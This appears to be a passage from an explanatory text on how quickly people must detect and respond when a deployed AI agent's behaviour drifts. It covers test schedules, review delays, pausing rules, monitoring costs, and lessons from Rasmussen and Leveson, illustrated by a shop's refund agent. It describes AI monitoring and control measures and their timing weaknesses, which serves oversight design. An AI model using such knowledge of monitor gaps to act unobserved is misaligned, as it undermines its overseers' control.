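If the shop tests weekly, takes two days to run each test, and needs three more to review the result and restore an older copy, the total is 12 days, which is too slow. Testing every three days would cut the total to 8. The shop could also keep the weekly test and pause the agent as soon as it fails a test, without waiting for the review, which would cut the total to 9. A larger test would also help because it could detect the rise earlier.

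When drift is fast, human review takes up most of the available time. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in half an hour. In August 2026 OpenAI described a rule for its own training runs and tests in which capable models use tools. Reviewers are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The rule limits the delay even when nobody is sure what happened. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Reviewers who have come to trust an agent may clear alarms too easily.

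Rasmussen identified the same problem in industry in 1997. Technology was changing much faster than management, and legislation changed even more slowly, so he thought a model of risk had to include the different time lags at each level. The gap is wider with agents, whose memory can change within minutes and weights within hours, while a company's safety policy changes over months and a law over years. A regulator can't meet the timing condition for any single agent, but it can require the people closest to the agent to meet it.

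Leveson says this kind of delegation is a common way to deal with delays, because lower levels get their feedback sooner. She warns that it has failed when managers stopped checking how well the delegated work was going. She also says higher levels must state explicitly what they value. A shop that lets software pause its refund agent should therefore decide which violations matter and have someone check both the pauses and the cases the software let through.

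If behaviour changes suddenly, the right side of the condition is zero, so no schedule of tests is fast enough. When feedback is missing, Leveson recommends restricting behaviour in advance. The American fighter pilots over Iraq could have talked to the Black Hawks if their commanders had told them to use an older radio mode, as they did for other friendly aircraft. Similarly, the shop could block the refund agent from making payments without a return until it has tested the agent's latest memory or model.
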